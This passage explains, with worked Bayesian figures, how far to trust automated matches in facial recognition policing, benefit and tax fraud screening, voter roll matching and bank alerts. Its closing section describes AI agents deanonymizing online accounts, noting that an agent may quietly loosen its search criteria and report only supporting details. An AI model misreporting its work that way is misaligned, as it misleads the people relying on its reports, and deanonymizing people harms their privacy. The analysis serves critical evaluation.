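The Met mainly argues that the cameras find dangerous people whom officers would otherwise spend much more time looking for. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests the cameras led to in the year to September 2025 involved violence against women and girls. One man arrested at the Notting Hill Carnival, a large street festival, had been wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. The Met also says 85% of Londoners support the technology. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail unless it can use technology to keep up with criminals.

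The harm from a false alert also seems to be small. The cameras wrongly flagged ten people that year. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The Met says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert. If a 5% probability is enough to justify asking someone a question, an alert that is 99.4% likely to be right is more than enough.

Critics have stronger arguments against the cameras than inaccuracy. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) calls them a tool of mass surveillance and points out that most of the people they flagged were not wanted for arrest. In the year to September 2025, only 46% of alerts led to an arrest, and in 2026, 52% did. A watchlist can include people the police want to check on, such as sex offenders living under court orders. Officers checking one such man found that he was using an app to hide his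 browsing history, which his order forbade, and he went to prison. An alert can therefore identify the right person and still give no reason to arrest them, and the 99.4% figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

In 2026 the Met scanned about 3,100 faces for each arrest. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on the cost and on how many of the people arrested the police would have caught anyway. The London politician Zoë Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, objects that the Met has not been open about the true cost of its deployments, which makes its claims about their benefits hard to judge. Garbett also argues that the technology adds to the over-policing of some Londoners. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that by September 2026 the railway trial had cost £320,000 and scanned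 more than 500,000 faces without leading directly to an arrest.

The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* describes a 2026 judgment that the force's use of the cameras is lawful. The judgment did not settle whether the benefits justify scanning millions of people.

### Wrongful arrests after searches of stored photographs

By July 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face recognition results. Three of the earliest it describes in detail date from 2019 and early 2020. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks, who spent ten days in jail despite an alibi placing him miles from the crime. Detroit police held Michael Oliver for three days and Robert Williams for about thirty hours. In a more recent case, Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail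 after a search by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida, which also ran the search in Robert Dillon's case.

Angela Lipps, who lives in Tennessee, spent even longer in jail. Officers arrested her in July 2025 at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota, and she was held for six months. Her lawsuit alleges that the North Dakota police treated a face recognition result as probable cause without other supporting evidence, according to McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

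At least four of the people on the ACLU's list lived in a different state from the police who wanted them, and Dillon lived 300 miles away. False hits would be expected to follow this pattern, because people who commit a crime often live nearby, while lookalikes can live anywhere the pool covers. A distant address is therefore a good reason to look for evidence that the candidate traveled to the area of the crime.

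The list is almost certainly incomplete. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but her case did not become public until April 2026. Christopher Gatlin's case took more than three years to become public, so some recent cases are probably still unknown. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) described another Jacksonville arrest after the ACLU had made its count. A case also can't be counted until the mistake is exposed, and defendants who never learn about the search can't challenge the match. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale, insisted that the software had picked the wrong man, but he could not get the records he needed to challenge the match.

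### What the number of wrongful arrests can't show

Nobody has published a national total of arrests that American police made after face searches, so the fifteen known wrongful arrests could represent a high or low error rate. They would be at least 1.5% of the total if police had made 1,000 such arrests, but the known cases would be only 0.015% of 100,000.

Even that total would not give the software's precision, because a wrong candidate becomes a wrongful arrest only if a detective believes the match and a judge or supervisor lets the arrest go ahead. A careful department might receive thousands of wrong leads without making a wrongful arrest, while a careless one with better software might make several. To work out precision, a department would have to record how many searches it ran, how many produced a lead, and how many of those leads were confirmed or ruled out by later evidence.

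New York's police department said that in 2019 it received 9,850 requests for face searches and found 2,510 possible matches. About a quarter of requests therefore produced a lead, but the department did not say how many of the leads were right. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, came closer to estimating the share of matches that are right. He said that the technology by itself would misidentify someone "96 percent of the time", as quoted in the ACLU's complaint for Robert Williams.

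That estimate is several years old, but it is plausible for poor images and a large pool, and it does not contradict London's 99.4%. The Met compares faces from its own cameras with a short list of people it has reason to expect in the area, while Detroit's detectives often had only a poor still of someone who might not have been in the database.

The software could still be useful if Craig's figure is right. If 4% of leads are correct, a detective who checks 25 of them can expect to find one culprit. For a serious crime with no other leads, that could be well worth the time, and this is the best argument for letting police search stored photographs. But a department that arrested everyone the software suggested would arrest 24 innocent people for each guilty one.

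### Differences between demographic groups

Average error rates can be misleading for a particular person. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that a 2019 NIST study of 189 algorithms found 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, with the highest rates for Black women.

If p is ten times higher for some group and recall is the same, a hit on someone in that group has only a tenth of the likelihood ratio. In the running example of a pool of a million, the ratio would fall from 95,000 to 9,500 and the probability that a hit is right from 9% to about 1%. (This assumes that the whole pool belongs to that group. In a mixed pool, fewer people would be likely to match, and the fall would be smaller.)

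More recent British tests also found large gaps between groups. In December 2025 the UK government published the results of tests that the National Physical Laboratory, a government research body, ran on the software police then used to search the Police National Database. The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who was not in the pool returned a hit. At one setting this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people, 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

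The table shows how these rates would affect the weight of a hit if the search found 90% of the people who were in the pool, regardless of group.

| Person in the picture | Searches with a false hit if the person is absent | Hit is right, if 50% of those sought are in the pool | Hit is right, if 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 99.96% | 99.6% |
| Black man | 0.4% | 99.6% | 96% |
| Asian | 4% | 96% | 71% |
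| Black woman | 9.9% | 90% | 50% |

A detective who had seen only the figure for white people would be far too confident in a hit on a Black woman. An average over all groups would still be wrong for almost everyone, so the analyst should use the rate for people like the person in the picture. The government said it had bought new software, which showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests.

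In 2023 the same laboratory tested the Met's live system and found no statistically significant differences between groups when the threshold was 0.6 or above, but more false matches for Black people when it was lower. The Met used a threshold of 0.64 at every deployment in 2026.

Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false facial recognition alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, and everyone ran the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5% of the time. If a quarter were, that would happen about once in 2,400 times.

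The makeup of the watchlist, as well as the software, may contribute to such an imbalance. If a watchlist contains a disproportionate number of young Black men, a young Black man who walks past has more potential lookalikes on it, so he is more likely to set off a false alert even if p is the same for every pair of similar people. Testing the software on balanced sets of photographs would not reveal this.

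Suppose a quarter of the three million faces belonged to Black people. Their false alert rate would have been about 1 in 94,000, compared with 1 in 1.1 million for everyone else. If correct alerts were equally common in both groups, 98.5% of alerts for Black people would still have been correct, compared with 99.9% for others. An officer would have good reason to trust an alert for either group. But an innocent Black passer-by would have been twelve times as likely as other innocent passers-by to get a false alert, and people who walk past the cameras daily face their risk each time.

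### "Lead only" policies and stricter rules

Many police departments say a face match is only a lead. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers a model policy under which a match does not by itself establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. The Jacksonville Beach police, who arrested Dillon, have had a similar rule since 2022. It requires officers to act on the department's "own identity determination", not solely on the search results.

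An officer could meet that requirement by comparing the two photographs and deciding they show the same person. As the ACLU points out, the policy doesn't say how good the original image must be, what other evidence an officer needs before holding a line-up or asking for a warrant, or what to tell the judge about the search. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, likewise blames officers for treating candidates as probable cause instead of investigating further.

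Suppose an officer compares the photographs and identifies the earlier candidate, who had a 12% chance of being the source, with a likelihood ratio of 3. A witness then picks the candidate from a line-up, with a ratio of 2.7. Even if the two judgements were independent, the probability would rise to only 52%. The file would contain a computer match and two identifications, but there would still be a 48% chance that the candidate was not the source.

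According to the ACLU, Detroit and Indiana both prohibit an arrest based only on a face search followed by a photo line-up. Detroit adopted its rule in 2024 to settle Robert Williams's lawsuit. Detroit officers need another kind of evidence, such as phone records or traffic camera footage of a car.

The stricter rules require other evidence but don't say how strong it must be, so an officer might count something weak, such as an old conviction. The rules could also stop police from arresting someone whose photograph is clear enough to make the match almost conclusive. That drawback seems acceptable when few departments can say how strong their matches are.

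At least twenty jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, have gone further and banned police use of face recognition, according to the ACLU. A ban prevents wrongful arrests of this kind, but the police also lose every correct lead. Without figures on how many leads are correct, neither supporters nor opponents of a ban can show which effect is bigger.

### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

In November 2026 a federal court considered whether police may arrest someone on a face match alone. On August 30, 2024, a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software. It returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and another man's Facebook profile, according to *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026). The lawsuit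 says the two men looked very different.

Without other evidence, neither man could have had more than a 50% chance of being the one in the bank. The complaint says that Kilmer chose Osorio without doing enough to verify the match, although his department's policy treated a match as only a lead. Osorio went to jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He then sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

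Kilmer denies wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge S. Chad Meredith refused on November 6. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports Meredith's view that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that somebody committed a crime. The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

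This ruling came early in the case. When a defendant asks for a dismissal, the judge assumes the complaint's factual claims are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would violate the law. Meredith has not found that Kilmer did what Osorio says, and Kilmer can raise immunity again once there is evidence. Other courts don't have to follow a single district judge's decision, though lawyers in similar cases, such as the one over Lipps's arrest, will probably cite it.

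The ruling also leaves open what counts as corroboration. Osorio says the police had only the match, so Meredith did not need to decide whether a line-up would have been enough. If courts accept a line-up built around a lookalike, police could comply with the ruling and still make the kind of arrest that Detroit and Indiana forbid.

Meredith's point about the warrant may prove more useful. The judge saw "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued it if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. A full explanation would have mentioned the second candidate, which alone would have shown that the software had produced at least one wrong answer. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

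## Fraud flags in benefits, tax and banking

Unlike police looking for one person, an agency that screens benefit claims doesn't know how many are fraudulent. It has to estimate that number before it can tell how much to trust a flag.

Suppose people make 10 million claims, 1% of them fraudulent, and screening software catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 2% of the honest claims. It will flag 90,000 fraudulent claims and 198,000 honest ones, so about 31% of the claims it flags will be fraudulent.

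The table changes the fraud rate in the first four rows and the software's threshold in the last two.

| Fraud rate | Frauds caught | Honest claims flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 2% | 9,000 | 199,800 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 2% | 45,000 | 199,000 | 18% |
| 1% | 90% | 2% | 90,000 | 198,000 | 31% |
| 5% | 90% | 2% | 450,000 | 190,000 | 70% |
| 1%, stricter threshold | 60% | 0.2% | 60,000 | 19,800 | 75% |
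| 1%, looser threshold | 97% | 10% | 97,000 | 990,000 | 9% |

As with the bank's fraud rule, the same software is much less precise where fraud is rare.

An agency choosing a threshold should look at the flags that each change would add. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 30,000 right flags and 178,200 wrong ones, so 14% of the extra flags are right. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds only 7,000 right flags and 792,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 1% are right. Most of the files added by the loose threshold are barely worth opening, even though its overall precision of 9% would make reading every file seem justified.

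Real fraud rates vary as widely as those in the table. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), fraud took an estimated 6.8% of spending on Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes, in the year to March 2026. Overpayments of every kind took only 0.2% of spending on the State Pension. If those percentages of claims were fraudulent, the same software would have a precision of 77% on Universal Credit and 8% on the State Pension.

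### Why investigated cases give a biased estimate

If the agency in the example estimated the fraud rate from the cases it investigated, it would get 31%, which is 31 times the true rate. It could instead count the 90,000 frauds it found, but that would leave out the 10,000 that the software missed. If the software caught only 30% of frauds, the agency would find 30,000, and nothing in its files would show that another 70,000 existed.

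The same gap appears in real figures from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, which also pays child benefit. HMRC finds fraud or error in about half of its usual child benefit enquiries, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), but estimates that fraud and error account for only 2% of its spending on the benefit.

The bias gets worse when an agency trains software on its old cases. Suppose two districts have the same fraud rate, but investigators check 20% of claims in one and 5% in the other. They will find four times as many frauds per claim filed in the first district. If the agency labels every unchecked claim as honest in the training data, the software will treat living in the first district as a sign of fraud. It will flag more claims there, and the fraud investigators find when they check those claims will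 be used to train the next version.

Random audits solve much of this problem. If the agency picks 10,000 of the 10 million claims at random and investigates them all, it should find about 100 frauds. That puts the fraud rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%, with 95% confidence. The agency can also check how many of those 100 frauds the software had flagged. If it had flagged 90, its recall is probably between 83% and 94%. But investigators would spend most of their time on about 9,900 honest people.

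The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates benefit fraud by sampling five or six benefits each year, using older rates for others, and applying the rate of a similar benefit to those it has never sampled. The National Audit Office reports that sampling covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26 and that estimated fraud was £6.8 billion.

Random audits may miss cash earnings that nobody recorded, and auditors have to judge people's intentions. DWP counts an overpayment as fraud if it suspects that the claimant meant to deceive, so an honest mistake can end up in the fraud total.

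Amsterdam built a machine-learning program, Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation, but its training cases differed from the real ones. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that over half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

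The program flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If that score was an accurate probability for the training cases, where the prior odds were about even, the same evidence gives a probability of only about 9% for real applications, where the prior odds were 7 to 93. Even 9% may be too high, because more than half of the city's investigations of applications found nothing wrong.

In early tests, Smart Check seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In a 2023 trial on nearly 1,600 live applications, it flagged more people than the caseworkers did, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which the city could have fixed. But the program also wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often than others, after the city tried to correct an earlier bias against migrants. The city abandoned the program in November 2023.

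### When low precision is acceptable

Screening can be worthwhile even when its precision is low. In the example, the agency has to check 3.2 flags to find one fraud. If a clerk can check a claim in ten minutes, without contacting the claimant or delaying a payment, honest claimants would never know they were flagged, and finding each fraud would take about half an hour. Even at the lowest fraud rate in the table, it would take less than four hours.

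DWP makes roughly this argument for a machine-learning program that screens requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable sums that new claimants can get while they wait for their first regular payment. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's assessment of the program's fairness, explains that the program refers high-risk requests to staff, who decide whether to pay. Staff don't see the risk score or know that the program made the referral. They also receive a random selection of low-risk requests, which guards against automation bias and helps to show what the program misses. When staff approve a flagged request, the claimant typically gets the money one day later than otherwise.

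This is a much better design than sending a reviewer a "93% match". But DWP doesn't say how often the flags are right. It says only that staff refuse flagged requests 2.9 times as often as requests in a random sample. (It describes the sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". That must mean the same fraction of each group, because if half the sample were high-risk, the ratio could never exceed 2.)

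With a ratio of 2.9, the share of flags that are right depends on how common fraud is. It is about 3% if 1% of requests are fraudulent and 29% if 10% are. This program separates fraud from honest requests far less well than the one in the opening example, where flagged claims are 31 times as likely to be fraudulent as the average claim.

DWP's other figures leave the program's precision uncertain. The department estimates that fraud and error accounted for between nothing and £60 million (7.5%) of the £800 million it paid in advances in 2024–25. If fraud and error affected a similar share of requests, the program's precision was between zero and about 22%. The range is wide because the department has no formal program of random enquiries into advances, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

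The savings have been small. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that over three years staff refused about 7,000 requests that the program had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. Nobody has published the program's cost. At a precision of 22%, finding 7,000 frauds would have meant delaying about 25,000 honest requests, and at 5%, about 133,000. A day's delay harms these people more than it would most, because they asked for an advance when they were short of money.

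The harm also falls unevenly. The program flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but staff were only 58% as likely to confirm a flag on someone in the older group. It flagged foreign nationals 2.3 times as often as British nationals, and flags on the two groups were right about equally often, so an honest foreign national was roughly twice as likely as an honest British national to have a payment held up. DWP has said it will retrain the program.

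### Automatic penalties in Michigan

The argument for checks that take little effort fails if an agency punishes people without checking. Michigan's unemployment agency did this from October 2013 to August 2015, using a $47 million computer system called MiDAS. The system's exact process isn't public, but its best-documented errors came from simple rules and faulty data, not from machine learning.

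Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reconstructs the process from court documents and interviews with lawyers. The system compared employers' records with claimants' records and flagged discrepancies. It then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's mailbox on the benefits website, which people who no longer claimed benefits had little reason to check. Claimants had 10 days to reply before the agency sent a letter charging them with fraud, and 30 days to appeal before it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. The agency could also add a penalty of four times the amount in dispute. The agency later acknowledged that no human had reviewed most of the cases.

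The system flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, so precision was 7% (Associated Press, 2017). Under the threshold rule, 7% is high enough to justify asking someone a question but far too low to justify a penalty.

The 93% doesn't apply to every case. State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) covers another group of 28,000 cases. The agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 47.5% of those. If the two groups don't overlap, about three quarters of all the findings reviewed by then were wrong. Estimates of how many people the state wrongly accused range from "at least 20,000" (Associated Press) to about 40,000 (University of Michigan, 2024).

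One rule caused 72% of the reversals in the group of 28,000. Employers report wages by quarter, and the agency spread each person's quarterly wages evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining seven. The rule assigns her about $460 in wages for every week, so she appears to have worked while claiming. The rule would therefore flag many honest claimants because they lost a job partway through a quarter. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes another fault, a data import problem that often left the system without the information it needed to judge a case.

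A clerk could have resolved many of these cases by asking the employer for weekly wages, but employers often didn't cooperate. In its review, the agency reversed the findings in these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, so some reversals may have cleared people who had worked while claiming benefits. The measured precision of a fraud flag depends on who has the burden of proof, and the review had put that burden back on the state.

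Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Two years later, it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The people who sued waited almost nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### Child benefit and the burden of proof

HMRC made a different mistake in 2025 by stopping flagged people's child benefit and then asking them to prove they were entitled to it. It didn't treat the flag as proof of fraud.

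People who move abroad usually lose child benefit, and many don't tell HMRC. To find them, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, compared child benefit records with information from airlines and gave HMRC the names of people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. This was data matching. HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff made every decision to suspend or end payments.

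In a 2024 pilot that went well, HMRC checked a random sample of 200,000 claimants against travel records and investigated 4,183 matches. Experienced staff first checked tax records for signs that the person still had a job in the UK, which cleared 527 people before anyone contacted them. HMRC found that 2,245 (61%) of the remaining 3,656 were ineligible. They made up 1.1% of the sample. Because the sample was random, this gives a rough national estimate of 77,000 ineligible families among the 6.9 million that receive the benefit.

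The full program began in August 2025 without the employment check. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use weren't available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The travel records also covered the previous five years instead of one, which HMRC didn't notice until later. By the end of October, it had suspended payments to 23,794 people.

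Many of them had never moved. The records showed planned journeys, so someone who cancelled a holiday could appear to have left. People seemed not to have returned if they flew out and came home by ferry, or if they were from Northern Ireland and came home over the land border from the Republic of Ireland. By April 2026, HMRC had found 38% of the 23,794 ineligible and had cleared 59%. The rest were still under investigation.

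The employment check was valuable because having a job in the UK has nothing to do with errors in airline data. HMRC brought back a simpler version in late October and used it to clear 5,327 people. If staff had made that check first, precision would have been about 49% instead of 38%, and those families would have kept their payments.

Even 38% is easily high enough to justify a letter. The harm came from suspending payments before anyone had replied. People who had travelled to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Some told reporters how stressful it was to lose income suddenly and have to hand over large amounts of personal evidence.

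HMRC saved very little by suspending payments before claimants could reply. An average family on the benefit has 1.7 children and receives about £170 a month, so paying all 9,010 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost about £1.5 million, some of which HMRC could have reclaimed. It expects the first round to save £60 million in comparison. When HMRC restarted the program in March 2026, it gave people at least a month to reply before suspending payments.

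A reversed burden of proof also distorts the figures. HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply and counted them as ineligible. Many had probably moved abroad, but others may have missed the letter or been unable to collect the documents. In the opening example, suppose the agency asks everyone it flags to prove their innocence, and a fifth of the honest people fail to do so. It will record 39,600 honest people as fraudsters alongside the 90,000 real ones, raising its apparent precision from 31% to 45%. Confusing letters will raise that figure further by causing more honest people to fail. If the agency then trains new software on those results, the software will learn to flag people who have trouble answering letters.

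HMRC's results may partly reflect this effect. If we count the people cleared by the employment check, 54% of matches in the pilot ended in a finding of ineligibility, compared with 38% in the full program. HMRC says the rate fell because it later let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. That probably helped honest claimants who would otherwise have failed to prove their case, but it may also have let some ineligible people through, and nobody knows how many there were of each.

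Early results can be just as misleading. In HMRC's child benefit checks, honest people replied quickly, and HMRC took longer to confirm that someone was ineligible. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that by the end of December, HMRC had resumed 17,048 of the 23,794 payments it had stopped, which seems to mean that at least 72% of the matches were wrong. By then, it had completed 93% of the cases it would eventually clear but only 10% of those it would find ineligible. Anyone who judged the program by its completed cases would have put its precision at about 6%.

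### Matching voters by name and birthdate

Fraud screening can also go wrong when two people have the same details. Crosscheck, a program in which American states shared their voter lists, looked for people registered in more than one state by matching first name, last name and date of birth. Indiana told local officials to cancel a registration if it matched a newer one in another state.

Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, estimated how many matches of this kind were people voting twice. They examined about 104 million records of votes in the 2012 presidential election and found 763,133 pairs with the same name and birthdate. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of records, which is also why small groups often include two people with the same birthday. Most of these matches could therefore be coincidences.

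Their method is to count the matches, then subtract the number that chance would produce. Suppose 500 voters named Michael Smith were born in 1970. They form 124,750 pairs, and if birthdays were spread evenly over the year, 1 pair in 365 would share one, or about 342 pairs. If the records show 345 matching pairs, about three of them are probably the same person voting twice. In general, for n voters with the same name and birth year, of whom m pairs share a birthday, the estimated number of double votes is

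(m − C × s) / (1 − s)

where C is the number of pairs, n(n−1)/2, and s is the chance that two such voters share a birthday.

That chance is higher than 1 in 365 because birthdays aren't spread evenly. More babies are born on weekdays than at weekends, and women named June are often born in June. Ignoring this would make some coincidences look like fraud. Goel and colleagues therefore estimated a separate pattern of birthdays for each first name.

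They concluded that about 21,700 of the 763,133 pairs were double votes, so 97% of the matches paired two different people. Nationally, about 1 vote in 4,000 would have been a double vote. Even that may be too high, because officials sometimes mark the wrong person as having voted. A North Carolina politician seemed to have voted in two states because his mother had signed next to his old registration in South Carolina. Such mistakes in just 1.3% of records would account for all of the apparent double votes.

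Name and birthdate matches become much more useful when combined with information on whether the last four digits of the two voters' Social Security numbers match, which Crosscheck's own data included. Among pairs of votes in those data with the same name and birthdate, only about 0.5% had matching digits. Two different people would share the digits by chance 1 time in 10,000. With 0.5% as the prior probability that both records belong to one person, matching digits raise that probability to about 98%.

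But being registered twice isn't fraud, since people often move without cancelling an old registration. The researchers used the digits to identify about 26,000 duplicate registrations in lists Crosscheck had sent to Iowa. Voters had used fewer than ten of these duplicates to vote twice in 2012. In more than 2,500 cases, the person had voted only under the older registration, which Indiana's rule would cancel. The rule could therefore get in the way of about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented.

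Using the same matches to send voters a letter asking which address was current would have done little harm. Cancelling a registration is much more harmful, because a voter may not discover the mistake until election day.

### Money-laundering alerts

Banks screen transactions for signs of money laundering, such as a series of cash deposits that are each just below the amount a bank must report. When a transaction triggers an alert, an analyst decides whether it is suspicious enough to report to the authorities.

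The share of alerts that lead to a report is an unreliable measure of precision, because a report records only a suspicion of crime. Suppose analysts report 5% of a bank's alerts, and a fifth of those reports concern real laundering. Then only 1% of alerts are correct, unless analysts also dismissed some correct alerts. A bank that files more reports to protect itself from regulators will appear to have better alerts even if it catches no more criminals.

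AI triage adds a second stage, in which software scores the alerts and the bank closes the lowest-scoring ones or moves them to the end of the queue. The next table uses invented figures to show how this might affect a bank with 100,000 alerts if triage closes half of them and keeps 98% of those that an analyst would have reported.

| | Without triage | With triage |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that analysts read | 100,000 | 50,000 |
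| Alerts that lead to a report | 5,000 | 4,900 |
| Share of alerts read that lead to a report | 5% | 9.8% |
| Reportable alerts that nobody reads | 0 | 100 |

The bank has halved the work and nearly doubled the share of alerts that lead to a report, but it has filed 100 fewer reports. This kind of triage can't find laundering that never triggered an alert. The bank might still catch more criminals if analysts used the time they saved to investigate the remaining alerts properly.

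The bank can't assume that the software keeps 98% of the reportable alerts. If it was trained on analysts' past decisions, it learned to reproduce their judgments, including their mistakes. The bank should send analysts a random sample of the closed alerts, mixed in with the others so that analysts can't tell them apart. In the example, if the 98% figure is right, a sample of 2,000 should contain about four that deserve a report. If analysts find 20, the software is probably missing about 500 reportable alerts, a tenth of the total. To find laundering that both the rules and the software missed, the bank would also need to examine some customers who had never triggered an alert.

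An analyst who reads an alert and dismisses it does the customer little harm. If the bank closes the account instead, an innocent customer may lose access to wages and rent money. They may also have trouble opening another account and not know what they need to disprove.

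## Searches run by AI agents

When an AI agent runs a search, often nobody knows how many candidates it checked or what rule it used. A bank that screens its accounts knows both, even if software then sorts the alerts. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as web search, and choose its own next step. Suppose someone asks one to find out who runs an anonymous account. The agent searches for a few details, reads the results, guesses at an occupation or a town, searches again, and stops when it finds somebody who seems to fit. It then writes a report explaining why this person is the answer.

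Bayes's rule applies to a match found by an AI agent as it does to any other, but the agent's report may contain almost none of the numbers needed for the calculation.

### What the agent leaves uncounted

An agent searching the open web has no defined pool. A search engine covers billions of pages but shows only a handful, and each new query brings up different people. People who write a lot under their own names turn up often, while others never appear. Whoever receives the match therefore doesn't know how many people the agent compared with the account, or how likely it was that the account's owner was among them.

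The agent also chooses which details to compare after it has seen the candidates. Suppose an account has revealed 12 unrelated details about its owner, each true of one person in ten, and the agent reports a man who matches on six. The chance that a random person matches on six particular details is one in a million. But the agent would have accepted any six, and the chance of matching on at least six of the 12 is about 1 in 1,850. About 540 people in a city of a million would therefore match at least as well as he does.

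The other six details matter too. Suppose the real owner has a 90% chance of matching on each detail, since people sometimes lie or change jobs. Each match then has a likelihood ratio of 9, and each conflict has one of 1/9. Six matches have a combined ratio of about 530,000. The ratio stays there if the agent found nothing about the other six details, but falls to 1 if all six conflict. A report that mentions only the matches reads the same in both cases. Language models write fluently, so the report will probably be persuasive whichever candidate it is about.

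As with DNA tests, checking people one after another until somebody matches doesn't weaken the match. But the reader needs to know how many people the agent never checked. Suppose 100,000 people are equally likely to own the account, and 1 in 1,000 would fit well enough for the agent to accept. If the agent stops at the first fit after checking 200 people, about 100 of the unchecked people would fit too, so the candidate has about a 1% chance of being the owner.

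An agent that finds nobody may also loosen its description, for example from "nurse in Leeds" to "health worker in Yorkshire". This raises the false match probability, and the agent may not mention the change in its final report.

### How often an agent names the wrong person

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how well an agent can identify people from their online writing. The researchers collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent with web access to identify each person. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Its precision was 90% and its recall was 67%.

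Two smaller tests gave less consistent results. Of 25 academics on Reddit, the agent named 13 correctly and 5 wrongly, a precision of 72%. Of 36 people who had discussed their careers there, it named 9 correctly and 1 wrongly.

Everyone in these tests had a known identity. In real use, many accounts belong to people whom nobody could identify from the web. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how this affects precision:

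precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a true match, and T is recall. M is how often the agent names the wrong person when a true match exists, and F is how often it names anyone when no true match exists. F is the false positive identification rate that NIST uses for face searches. In the test of 338 people, T was 67% and M was 7.4%, but the test could not measure F.

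Suppose F is also 7.4%, and only 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to people with a findable identity. The agent names 67 of those 100 correctly and 7 wrongly. It also wrongly gives a name for 67 of the other 900. Only 67 of the 141 names are right, so precision falls from 90% to about 47%.

Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real accounts, because a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often on an ordinary profile. But F could easily be higher than 7.4%. The agent found the right person in 226 cases, so it could only name a wrong one in the other 112. It did so in 25 of them, or 22%. If people with no findable identity are like those 112, F is about 22%.

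| Share of people with a findable identity | Precision if F is 7.4% | Precision if F is 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 82% | 69% |
| 10% | 47% | 24% |
| 1% | 8% | 3% |

The 22% is a guess, since an agent might give up more readily when nobody fits. But low values of π are realistic, because each search cost between $1 and $4. At that price, an organization could afford to investigate thousands of accounts even if it had no reason to think their owners could be found.

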